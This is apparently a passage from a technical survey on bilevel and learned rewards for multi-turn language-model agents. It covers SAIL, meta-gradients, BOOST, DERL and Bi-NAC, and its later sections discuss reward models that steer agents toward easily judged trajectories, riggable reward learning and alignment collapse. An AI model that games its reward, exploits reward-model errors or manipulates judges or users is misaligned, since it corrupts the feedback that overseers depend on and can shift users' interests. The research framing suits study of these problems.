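| Model and dataset | DPO | SAIL | SAIL with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, helpfulness and safety | 26% | 29% | 43% |
| Qwen 0.5B, instructions | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, instructions | 11% | 15% | 30% |
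| Llama-3 8B, instructions | 22% | 23% | 34% |

For Phi-3, the win rate is misleading because plain SAIL tied 60% of its comparisons. With the penalty, the model won more often but also lost more often (30% against 25%), and its average score was slightly worse. Wu and colleagues also trained only the last layer, which is the setting closest to their theory. In that setting, the best penalty raised SAIL's win rate from 1% to 4% for Qwen, from 16% to 23% for Phi-3 and from 5% to 13% for Llama-3.

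Plain SAIL beat DPO by only one to four points in the table above, well below its 11-point lead in 2024. Another test also suggests a small benefit. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extended SAIL to rankings of several responses and used the two-response version as a baseline, with a fixed reward model as the judge. On Qwen3-8B, that reward model preferred the trained model's response to the initial model's 67.2% of the time. But GPT-4 preferred it to the dataset's chosen response 25.0% of the time, compared with 24.6% before training.

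### What changes over many turns

The substitution defines the reward in terms of the policy, so it cannot include a separate reward model. A developer who already has one, such as a step-level model trained alongside an automatic checker, can recover its scores from the policy only if the policy is exactly optimal for them. After a few training steps, the log-ratios give the reward for which the current policy is optimal, which may be quite different from the model's scores. If the network cannot represent the optimal policy, this mismatch remains however long it trains.

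The environment causes another difficulty. Let $G(h)$ be the highest KL-penalised reward that the agent can expect from history $h$ onwards. For the optimal policy, adding up the log-ratios over an episode gives

$$r(\tau) = \beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)} + G(o_0) + \sum_t\Big(G(h_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[G(h_{t+1})\mid h_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

The value $G(o_0)$ is the same for two episodes of the same task, so it cancels as $Z(x)$ did. The last sum measures how much better or worse the environment's replies were than the agent could expect. It generally differs between episodes, so it does not cancel.

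Suppose an agent calls the same search tool in two episodes, and the tool works in one and fails in the other. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A Bradley-Terry judge using that reward would prefer the success 73% of the time. But the actions are identical, so their log-ratios are identical and the substitution predicts 50%.

In a deterministic environment such as WebShop, the luck term is zero and the substitution is exact for whole trajectories. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses this form for agents that call tools. It treats a complete trajectory as one response, applies the DPO loss to pairs of trajectories, and splits each trajectory's probability into the probabilities of its actions. The paper describes this supervision as coarse, since one preference judgment covers every step.

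At each turn the normalising constant depends on the agent's state, which can differ between two trajectories. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) instead change the problem so that the constant no longer depends on the state. They replace the penalty on the policy with one on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. They also adjust the Bradley-Terry model for trajectories of different lengths. The resulting loss worked well on three multi-turn agent datasets.

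Both papers extend DPO, which supplies only the direct term. A full trajectory version of SAIL would also need the response term, summed over the agent's own actions in both trajectories. Estimates of that sum become noisier with every turn. SAIL was already unstable with large coefficients on single responses, so a long task would probably need many more episodes, a well-chosen baseline to subtract from $F_\theta$, or a smaller coefficient, which would keep only part of the gradient.

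## Judging a learned reward by what the trained agent achieves

SAIL and most of the other methods so far judge a reward by how well it predicts preferences between the agent's own trajectories. A developer can instead judge it by training an agent on the reward and counting how many held-out tasks the agent completes. The reward model's scores affect that count only through the agent's training.

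### An outer objective with no direct term

Let $M(\theta)$ be the independent measure, with higher values better. For WebShop, it could be the share of unseen instructions for which the agent buys the right item. The outer objective, now to be maximised, and its gradient are

$$\Phi(\phi) = M\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big), \qquad \nabla\Phi(\phi) = J(\phi)^\top\,\nabla M(\theta^*).$$

The reward parameters appear only inside $\theta^*$. If we freeze the policy, the objective has the same value for every reward model and its derivative is zero, so alternating updates can't optimise it. The whole gradient comes from the response term. The same was true of the likelihood form of inverse reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues write that problem in a general form where the outer loss can be any measure of the difference between the trained policy and the expert's data.

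*From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to ordinary model fitting. The inner problem trains a model by policy gradient on a learned reward plus a bonus for randomness, and the outer problem judges that reward by the likelihood of a dataset under the trained model. A one-dimensional version can be solved by hand. Suppose the data have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and the model draws its outputs from a normal distribution with mean $a$ and variance $b$. The reward for an output $\hat y$ when the true value is $y$ is $-u(\hat y - y)^2$, with $u$ as its only parameter. The average reward is $-u\big[(a-m)^2 + b + s^2\big]$, and a bonus of weight 1 adds $\tfrac12\log b$ plus a constant. The total is highest when $a = m$ and $b = 1/(2u)$, so a larger $u$, which penalizes errors more, produces a narrower distribution.

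At this best response, the average log-likelihood of the data is $-\tfrac12\log(2\pi b) - s^2/(2b)$, which depends on $u$ only through $b$. With $s^2 = 4$ and $u = 1$, the model's variance $b$ is 0.5 and the log-likelihood is −4.57. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $b$ is 7, and the derivative of $b$ with respect to $u$ is −0.5, so the full gradient with respect to $u$ is −3.5. Following this gradient lowers $u$ to $1/(2s^2) = 0.125$, where the model's variance matches the data's and the log-likelihood is −2.11.

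Benechehab and colleagues prove the corresponding result for vectors. In a synthetic test with a neural network, implicit differentiation brought $u$ from 1 to near the predicted optimum. They also trained models to predict the next state of a simulated running robot, with negative log-likelihood as the outer measure (lower is better). On one of three datasets, it was 5.28 with a fixed squared-distance reward and 2.08 with the learned one. Maximum-likelihood training, which optimizes this measure directly, reached 0.47, although its squared prediction error was more than twice as large (4.25 against 1.90). They did not test language models.

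The case against fitting the data directly is stronger for long episodes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a result that copying an expert's actions is suboptimal, with a bound on the lost reward that grows with the square of the episode length. It describes inverse reinforcement learning as the alternative.

Task success raises a similar question, since a developer who can measure it could use it as the reward. If training always found the best policy for the relevant tasks, no learned reward could do better than task success. A learned reward can help because real training stops before reaching that policy, and an agent that rarely succeeds gets little information from success alone. It can also help if the training tasks differ from the tasks that matter. When training stops early, the relevant response is the policy learned in a limited number of updates,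 which may be far from the exact best response.

### Differentiating through a policy update

A *meta-gradient* is the derivative of the outer measure through one or more steps of training. Start from a policy $\theta$ and take one policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ on the learned reward:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g(\phi,\theta), \qquad g(\phi,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[r_\phi(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

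The old policy $\theta$ stays fixed, so $\phi$ affects $M(\theta')$ only through $g$. For a single reward parameter $\phi_k$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial M(\theta')}{\partial\phi_k} = \eta\;\nabla M(\theta')\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial\phi_k}.$$

This is an inner product between the direction in which the policy should move to improve the outer measure and the change in the policy update that $\phi_k$ causes. If they point the same way, $\phi_k$ should rise. Substituting the formula for $g$ gives the gradient for all the reward parameters at once:

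$$\nabla_\phi M(\theta') = \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[\big(\nabla M(\theta')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big)\,\nabla_\phi r_\phi(\tau)\Big].$$

A trajectory's score therefore rises if making that trajectory more likely would improve the outer measure. The calculation uses trajectories from the old policy for the average and new ones from the updated policy to estimate $\nabla M(\theta')$, and it doesn't require a Hessian.

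In the one-click shop, the agent buys the right item with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, and $M$ is that probability. The reward model scores the right item $\phi$ and the wrong one 0. At $\theta = 0$, the agent buys the right item half the time, and the policy gradient is $0.25\,\phi$. With $\phi = 0$ and $\eta = 1$, the update leaves the policy unchanged, so $\nabla M$ is 0.25 and the meta-gradient is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Raising $\phi$ from 0 to 1 raises the agent's success rate after one update from 50% to 56.2%, close to the predicted gain of 6.25 percentage points.

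Looking only one step ahead favours rewards that act quickly. Suppose an agent succeeds only if it types a good search query, which it does 50% of the time, and selects the right product option, which it does 1% of the time. The two choices are independent, and the reward model has a separate score for each, both starting at zero. The table compares the one-step gradient of the success rate with the gradient through the KL-penalised best response, for $\eta = \beta = 1$.

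| Score being raised | One-step gradient | Best-response gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Good query (50% likely) | 0.00063 | 0.0025 |
| Right option (1% likely) | 0.00005 | 0.0050 |

The best-response gradient correctly gives the option score twice as much weight as the query score, because the agent usually fails when choosing an option. The one-step gradient gives the query score about thirteen times as much weight as the option score, because rewarding a choice that the agent makes 1% of the time hardly changes the policy after one policy-gradient step.

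Differentiating through more steps reduces this bias. If the policy starts at its optimum for the current reward and takes $K$ further steps, the response Jacobian through those steps is

$$J_K = \eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(I + \eta\,\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V\big)^k\;\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}V.$$

As $K$ grows, this sum approaches the implicit-differentiation formula if the steps are small enough and the Hessian is invertible. In the earlier two-action example with $\beta = \phi = \eta = 1$, one step captures 20% of the exact response and ten steps capture 89%. But more steps require more memory for intermediate results, which is why Benechehab and colleagues chose implicit differentiation. For an agent, every step after the first also uses trajectories that depend on $\phi$, so each adds another noisy score-function term.

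The approach is older than language-model agents. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 paper by Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh for learning rewards by taking gradients through the agent's own update. In that paper, an agent trained on the sum of the task's reward and a learned "intrinsic" reward. The method then adjusted the intrinsic reward to increase the task reward that the updated policy earned.

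### BOOST: choosing which trajectories to learn from

*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of signal to learn weights for training data. Its method, BOOST, does not learn a reward, and it trains on fixed trajectories, so the weights cannot change which trajectories are in the data. BOOST is still a useful test because it trains multi-turn language-model agents using a bilevel objective that has no direct term.

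Half of the mixed training data is synthetic. A language model reads the first two steps of a real episode, then continues it by playing both the agent and the environment. These continuations vary in quality. In one WebShop example, the model clicked on a product that had never appeared in the search results. A small network with parameters $\phi$ therefore weights each trajectory. The outer measure is the trained agent's loss on held-out real trajectories.

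BOOST uses a penalty method with two policies. One policy, $\psi$, trains on the weighted data. The other, $\theta$, starts each round as a copy of $\psi$ and takes a few steps that also reduce the validation loss. A training trajectory's weight then rises if its loss is lower under $\theta$ than under $\psi$. To first order, this update is the one-step meta-gradient again. Since $\psi$ is near its optimum on the weighted data, $\theta$ differs from it mainly by a move that lowers the validation loss. That move also lowers a trajectory's loss when the trajectory's gradient points the same way as the validation gradient.

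The table shows average rewards for agents that learn by predicting future reward, with small training sets. The WebShop agent used Llama-3-8B, and the other two used GPT-2.

| Training data and weights | WebShop | Car sales | Twenty Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, equal weights | 0.24 | 26.7 | 1.01 |
| Real and synthetic, equal weights | 0.23 | 31.1 | 1.01 |
| Real, learned weight for each trajectory | 0.32 | 36.3 | 2.90 |
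| Real and synthetic, one learned weight for each source | 0.35 | 41.6 | 2.80 |
| BOOST | 0.40 | 40.9 | 3.46 |

The validation trajectories come from the same product types, car brands and word categories as the test tasks, while the main training data do not. BOOST also trains $\theta$ directly on the validation trajectories, so some of its lead over equal weighting may come from seeing that data. Comparing BOOST with the method that uses one weight per source is fairer because both use the same validation data and bilevel objective. BOOST has a moderate advantage over that method on two tasks and none on the third.

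Verma and colleagues also tested how much it matters to keep $\theta$ close to the inner optimum. They switched three features on and off: updating the two policies and the weights in separate phases, restarting $\theta$ from $\psi$ each round, and changing the weights more slowly than the policies. The gap in the last column is the difference between the training losses of $\theta$ and $\psi$, divided by the loss of $\psi$.

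| Separate phases | Restart from $\psi$ | Slow weights | WebShop reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.433 | 0.005 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.405 | 0.012 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.269 | 0.445 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.209 | 0.463 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.207 | 0.106 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.365 | 0.096 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.233 | 1.941 |
| No | No | No | 0.196 | 1.895 |

With all three features off, the bilevel method did no better than equal weighting, which scored 0.23 to 0.28 with the two WebShop models. The two runs with the smallest gaps had the highest average rewards, although the difference between the second and third runs (0.405 against 0.365) is within the noise. A run with a gap of 0.106 doesn't fit as well, since it scored only 0.207, but its standard error was 0.145. The pattern fits the earlier warning that two-policy estimates fail when the policies differ for reasons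 other than the outer measure.

### Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning: sampling whole rewards

Not all bilevel systems for multi-turn language-model agents learn a reward. *BRIDGE* (2026), for example, trains search agents with a document retriever at the inner level and the agent's policy at the outer level. Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning (DERL), from Cheng and colleagues, comes closest to a bilevel reward learner for such agents. They motivate it by the way human experts learn over many trials how changing the reward will change the policy's behaviour.

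DERL avoids differentiating through training altogether. A small language model, the *proposer*, writes a reward as a short arithmetic formula. A separate policy trains on each formula for a fixed budget, and its success rate $v$ on validation tasks becomes the proposer's own reward. With $\omega$ for the proposer's parameters and $q_\omega(\phi)$ for the probability that it writes formula $\phi$, the outer gradient is

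$$\nabla_\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim q_\omega}\big[v(\phi)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim q_\omega}\big[v(\phi)\,\nabla_\omega\log q_\omega(\phi)\big].$$

This is the score-function rule applied to rewards instead of trajectories. The new policy trains on trajectories it generates itself, so $v$ includes every effect of the reward on what the agent does and sees over the whole training budget. But each training run yields only one number. That would not be enough to fit a reward model with a billion parameters, but it can guide a choice between short formulas.

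For agents, each formula combines four quantities. $g_1$ indicates whether the task succeeded, and $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$ are the average scores a rule-based check gives to steps in the first, middle and last third of the episode. Under the formula $g_1 + g_2 g_3/2 - g_4/3$, a successful episode with step averages of 0.5, 1 and 0 earns 1.25.

Cheng and colleagues tested DERL on ALFWorld, the text-based household environment, and ScienceWorld, which has simple science tasks such as measuring a melting point. The proposer had 0.5 billion parameters and the agent 1.5 billion. After the search, they trained a fresh agent on the chosen reward. DERL-base uses one formula throughout, while DERL-full changes the formula during training. The table gives success rates over four seeds. "Familiar" tasks resemble those in training, "varied" tasks have new objects or instructions, and "new" tasks are of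 types held out from training.

| Tasks | Success only | Average of the four quantities | RLVMR, a hand-designed step reward | DERL-base | DERL-full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar | 76.6 | 88.1 | 89.1 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, varied | 71.1 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| ALFWorld, new | 29.7 | 30.5 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 21.1 | 37.9 | 46.9 | 47.7 | 98.2 |
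| ScienceWorld, varied | 13.7 | 31.3 | 34.4 | 43.0 | 95.3 |
| ScienceWorld, new | 10.9 | 18.0 | 26.5 | 30.1 | 31.3 |

The large gains on new kinds of ALFWorld task matter most because neither the search nor the final training used those tasks. On ScienceWorld, DERL-full succeeds about twice as often as DERL-base on familiar tasks, but the two are almost equal on new ones. Both final agents trained from scratch for about 100 passes through the data, so the choice and order of the three formulas must explain most of that difference.

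These comparisons don't show whether the outer gradient was responsible, because DERL also used far more computation than the baselines. For ALFWorld, DERL-base ran 16 rounds of search with eight formulas per round, or 128 training runs of 40 passes each. The search alone took about 51 times as many passes as training the final agent. DERL-full used less computation, about as much as eight full training runs.

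A separate test on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, does control for computation. A random search sampled formulas from the untrained proposer without updating it. Since this objective has no direct term, removing the outer gradient leaves only random search. In another variant, GPT-4o read the previous round's formulas and scores and wrote new formulas, but its parameters stayed fixed.

| How the search found the reward | Average accuracy of trained policies, first to last round | Final policy |
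|---|---|---|
| No search, correct answers only | – | 75.8% |
| Random search | 76.1% → 74.8% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o as proposer | between 76.2% and 77.0% | 77.2% |
| DERL-base | 75.1% → 78.3% | 79.2% |

Updating the proposer therefore added 2.7 points over random search. This is better evidence for an outer gradient than a comparison between complete systems, although the task is single-turn and the margin is modest. When Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign of the formatting check, the proposer learned to correct for this by giving the check a negative coefficient.

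The agent comparisons exclude learned reward models because they need extra training and these tasks have checkable outcomes. The results therefore don't show whether a reward chosen for its effect on the agent is better than a step reward from alternating updates, such as iStar's.

### Bi-NAC: when both levels have the same goal

With an independent outcome measure, there is sometimes no response term left to estimate. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models together in a system called Bi-NAC. The actor answers a question, the critic writes feedback on the answer, and the actor tries again. A checker gives 1 if the second answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The system is meant to provide useful information when correct answers are rare. In a coding test with a one-billion-parameter model, 74% of the groups of answers used in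 ordinary training gave no learning signal.

The critic supplies text rather than a score. This text is part of the trajectory, so the critic's parameters $\phi$ affect the outcome even when the actor is fixed, and the direct term is not zero. The actor and the critic also maximise the same quantity, the success rate of the second answer, so the response term vanishes when the actor is optimal, as it does in a zero-sum game. In that case, an ordinary policy-gradient step on the critic follows the full gradient.

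Bi-NAC nevertheless adds a bilevel penalty with strength $\lambda$. In the critic's update, a piece of feedback $z$ effectively receives the weight

$$(1+\lambda)\,R_\theta(z) - \lambda\,R_{\theta^*}(z),$$

where $R_\theta(z)$ is the current actor's success rate after reading $z$ and $R_{\theta^*}(z)$ is that of an optimal actor. Once the actor is optimal, the penalty cancels. Before then, it can work against the stated aim of helping the actor after it adapts. Suppose one comment leads to success 30% of the time now and 50% after training, while another leads to success 25% of the time in both cases. With $\lambda = 1$, the weights are 0.10 and 0.25, so the update favours the comment that is worse both now and later.

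The penalty still improved results in the reported experiment, which used a one-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In the results below, each first-answer figure is the final accuracy minus the reported gain between the two answers.

| System | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained actor, generic feedback | 32.2% | 39.6% |
| Trained critic, untrained actor | 29.2% | 38.0% |
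| Both trained, no bilevel penalty | 32.2% | 41.8% |
| Bi-NAC | 35.2% | 46.6% |

The penalty raised final accuracy by 4.8 points. Accuracy on the first answer, which the actor gives before the critic writes anything, rose by 3.0 points, so better feedback at test time explains less than half of the gain. The penalty also multiplies the actor's gradient by $1+\lambda$, so removing it changes the actor's training as well as the critic's. Since the response term is zero at the actor's optimum, the gain probably comes from how the two models learn before the actor reaches that optimum.

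Whatever the explanation, training the critic and actor together was worthwhile. A pair of one-billion-parameter models reached 46.6% on MATH-500 after 16.5 hours of training, while a single three-billion-parameter model without feedback reached 41.4% after 18.5 hours. Rounds of feedback after the first added little. With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose from 62.4% on the first answer to 70.2% on the second and 71.6% on the third, then stayed near 71%.

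### What a trusted measure costs

Judging a reward by the agent's success requires a measure of success that stays reliable for every agent the search produces. A simulated shop or household can provide one because a program can check the final state. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) points out that many agent tasks have no unique correct answer and no stable way to verify one. Planning a holiday or advising someone on a difficult decision might be examples.

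Comparisons between rewards are noisy even with a perfect checker. If two rewards each produce an agent with a 60% success rate and we test both agents on 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 6.9 percentage points. With 1,000 tasks it is 2.2 points, about the size of DERL's lead over random search in mathematics. Reusing the same validation tasks in every round can also select rewards that just happen to suit those tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that test performance rose along with validation performance, so this was not a serious problem in their runs.

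People could judge open-ended tasks, but they would have to make many judgments, because old ones do not apply to a new agent's trajectories. A search as large as DERL's on ALFWorld, which trained 128 agents, would need 12,800 judgments even with only 100 judged conversations per agent. By comparison, Christiano and colleagues needed 900 comparisons to teach a robot to backflip. Meta-gradients need fewer complete training runs, but they still need fresh outcomes for every reward update to estimate how the outcome changes with the policy.

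An automatic judge would be cheaper, but it would bring back the problem of an unreliable reward model at the outer level. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* instead avoids outside labels by grouping the agent's final answers by meaning and rewarding turns that make a reliable group more likely. This can help assign credit within an episode, but it would be a risky outer measure because a reward that taught the agent to give the same wrong answer every time could score well on agreement.

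## What the full gradient pushes a reward model to do

A developer without a trustworthy measure of success can still judge a reward model by how well it predicts preferences between the agent's own trajectories. Following the full gradient then lowers the preference loss $\Phi$, as intended. But this loss depends on both how good the predictions are and how predictable the judge's verdicts are, so the response term can lower it by leading the agent to trajectories that are easier to judge.

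### A perfect reward model can still lower its loss

Suppose the judge prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability $P^*$, and the reward model predicts $P_\phi$. The expected loss on the pair has two parts:

$$L_\phi(\tau_1,\tau_2) = H(P^*) + \mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P_\phi).$$

The divergence measures the prediction's error and is zero when the prediction is right. The entropy, $H(P^*) = -P^*\log P^* - (1-P^*)\log(1-P^*)$, measures how unpredictable the verdict is, and no reward model can reduce it for a given pair.

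If the reward model matches the judge's probabilities exactly, the divergence is at its minimum for every pair, so the direct term is zero. The response term becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[H\big(P^*(\tau_1,\tau_2)\big)\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_t \nabla_\phi\log\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}\big(a^i_t\mid h^i_t\big)\Big],$$

which is generally not zero, because some pairs have more entropy than others. Gradient descent therefore changes a perfect reward model so that the agent produces more pairs with predictable verdicts.

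If the judge's verdict on a pair goes one way 95% of the time, its entropy is about 0.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At 60%, the entropy is about 0.67 nats. If the agent produces equal numbers of both kinds of pair, a perfect reward model has an average loss of 0.436. If 80% of the pairs have the 95% verdicts, the loss falls to 0.293, even though the reward model's predictions have not improved.

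In a task with several turns, this steering may not even reduce accuracy. Suppose a travel assistant opens each session by either comparing prices or discussing destinations. Judges agree 95% of the time on which of two price comparisons is better, but only 60% of the time on destinations. To judge the later turns fairly, the developer only compares sessions with the same opening. A bonus $b$ for every session that opens with prices then cancels out of every comparison, but it still affects which opening the agent chooses. The table assumes that $\beta = 1$ and that the agent would choose each opening half the time without a bonus.

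| Bonus $b$ | Sessions that open with prices | Loss | Direct term | Response term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.436 | 0 | −0.119 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.326 | 0 | −0.093 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.221 | 0 | −0.021 |

The response term is negative throughout, so gradient descent keeps raising the bonus. The reward model ends up strongly favouring price comparisons without any evidence for doing so, and none of the preference comparisons can correct it. An equivalent bonus would be harmless for a model that answers single prompts, because its answers don't affect which prompts it receives.

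Comparing sessions with different openings would limit the bonus but not remove it. Suppose half of all comparisons are between sessions with different openings, and the judge has no preference between the openings. For a small bonus, the resulting prediction error raises the loss in proportion to the square of the bonus, while easier verdicts lower the loss in direct proportion to the bonus. The full gradient leads to a bonus of about 0.46. The agent then opens with prices 61% of the time, and the loss falls from 0.564 to 0.551.

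### Stable points and optima

In this last version, a bonus of zero is a stable point because refitting leaves it unchanged. Alternating updates are used to find such points, while the full gradient is used to find the optimum, which here has the false bonus of 0.46. If a developer reached 0.46 and then refitted once with the sessions held fixed, the bonus would return to zero.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two kinds of point lie close together if the loss is strongly convex and does not change too steeply, and the data depend only weakly on the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that when the data depend more strongly on the model, the only stable point can have the highest loss of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin, when each model is evaluated on the data it produces.

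For example, suppose a model with one parameter $\theta$ has loss $\tfrac12\theta^2 - z\theta$ on a data point $z$, and produces data with $z = 0.8\,\theta$. The best fit to any $z$ is $\theta = z$, so each refit shrinks $\theta$ by 20%, and repeated refitting converges to zero. But the model's loss on the data it produces is $-0.3\,\theta^2$, which is highest at zero.

For a reward model, closing the gap between a stable point and the optimum is worthwhile if the loss falls because the agent behaves better or the predictions improve, but not if it falls because the verdicts become more predictable. A stable point can also be a bad reward. When the developer compares only sessions with the same opening, every value of the bonus is stable, so alternating updates leave a bad initial value in place.

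### Hidden incentives to change the data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the same danger for machine learning in general. A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modeling its users better, or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive *present* if changing the data would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learning algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

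In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other at the next step. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, which trained many models in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the models often made a worse prediction at one step that made the data easier to predict at the next, even though the loss function had not changed.

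The outer loop had a similar effect in a simulated news service, where showing an article made users more interested in its topic. The recommenders became accurate faster, but users' interests also changed sooner and more. This extra change appeared only with recommenders whose accuracy was above 60%.

The argument applies to a reward model only if the model influences its own data, some of the data it could bring about is easier to predict than the rest, and its training accounts for this influence. A preference loss on the agent's own trajectories meets the first two conditions, but only the full gradient meets the third. The full gradient adds the response term, which in the paper's terms reveals an incentive that alternating updates hide.

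Omitting the term does not guarantee that the incentive stays hidden. A developer who trains several reward models with alternating updates, then keeps the one with the lowest loss on its own agent's data, has added an outer loop by hand. Incentives can also appear without an outer loop. In another test by Krueger and colleagues, a simple reinforcement learner that should have valued only its immediate reward chose the action with the better long-term result 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its consecutive actions were correlated, so it credited its current action with the benefit of the previous one.

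Krueger and colleagues stress that changing the data isn't always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to make its own predictions false by preventing crashes. A reward model is likewise meant to change the agent's trajectories, so the concern is only about changes that make trajectories easier to score without making them better.

### When the agent anticipates the reward model

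An agent might also try to influence what its reward model learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that maximise whichever reward function they end up learning. In its example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue. A child who learns to value banking gets 10 points from it, while a child who learns to value medicine gets only 1. The mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, so the child asks the mother.

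The paper calls this learning process *riggable*, because the agent's actions change the reward function it can expect to learn. If asking the mother carries an extra one-point penalty under both reward functions, the child still asks her and gets 9 points instead of 1, even though asking her is the worse choice under either one. An agent may also avoid learning. In a grid version of the example, both parents would have recommended medicine, so the agent asked neither and collected the banker's money. It valued this plan at 4.9 points because it still gave banking a 50% chance of being right, but the plan was worth −0.1 under the correct reward function.

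A stricter condition requires the process to be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the learned reward depends only on facts about the environment. Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any process uninfluenceable by using the reward that the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. Fitting a reward model once, to the initial policy's trajectories, is a similar approach, but it brings back the problem of data that don't cover the trained agent's behaviour.

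Their argument assumes that the agent knows how its reward will be learned and plans for the final result. Neither alternating updates nor the full gradient of $\Phi$ trains a policy to do this. The policy trains on the current reward model and gets no credit for changing the next one, so the argument doesn't apply directly to methods such as A-PARL.

It does apply when the roles are reversed, as in STA-RLHF (Makar-Limanov and colleagues, 2024). *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes STA-RLHF as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The reward model leads and the policy follows in A-PARL, whereas in STA-RLHF the language model leads, taking into account how the reward model will change when refitted on its outputs. STA-RLHF uses nested optimisation to search for the equilibrium.

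Anticipating the refit can be good for the policy. Suppose a judge gives each response an honest numerical score, and the reward model includes an adjustable constant. A least-squares fit then makes the average predicted score equal to the judge's average score. A policy that anticipates this fit therefore maximises the judge's actual average score, apart from the KL penalty, and gains nothing by exploiting errors that the refit will correct. But if the agent can influence the judge, it gains by doing so, as Armstrong and colleagues warn. The protection against exploiting errors is also weaker when the judge compares responses instead of scoring them, because comparisons do not determine the average score.

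Gauthier and colleagues derive the extra term for the case where the policy leads and the reward model is refitted in response. They argue that without this term, the policy exploits the reward model's errors and refitting can reinforce those errors, a failure they call alignment collapse. But they note that the exact term gives a bonus to responses that push the reward model towards overrating them. Their practical method, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), uses a simpler correction that penalises overrated responses.

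They tested FPO on Llama-3.2-1B, with another language model as the judge. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight responses to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest corrected score. A separate model then compared the final policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

| FPO correction | Wins against standard RLHF | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
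| Uses the judge's preferences to choose responses | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Estimates errors from the reward model's last update | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The large win in the first row is partly due to extra information, because standard RLHF had no access to the judge when choosing responses. The second row is a fairer comparison, and its margin is small. In smaller simulations, alignment collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true utility, and a larger reward model could substantially improve standard RLHF without any correction.

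### Leaving out a path on purpose

A developer can deliberately give no credit for a dangerous influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this idea for environments with a *delicate* part, which is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate actions. A user's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an agent's actions that do not pass through the delicate part.

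In their simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 point and the short way is worth 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

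Farquhar and colleagues also tried this in the news simulation, treating users' interests as the delicate part. They scored recommenders as though users' interests had stayed fixed or had changed independently of the recommendations. Interests then changed less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Krueger and colleagues had earlier proposed moving each model between copies of the environment. That worked in their simple tests but not in this simulation.

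Alternating updates have the same structure because they give the reward model no credit for its influence on the trajectories. On this view, the omission is an incidental safeguard in the usual algorithm.

Holding the trajectories fixed removes the incentive to seek easy verdicts but doesn't ensure that the agent behaves well. The safeguard also depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm when nothing rewards them. (This differs from the stability of a point under refitting.) Their news simulation did not meet this condition, since even random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat. Reward learning may not meet it either. In the Pong runs with only early comparisons, the agent learned to prolong rallies forever, although nothing in the reward model's training favoured that result.

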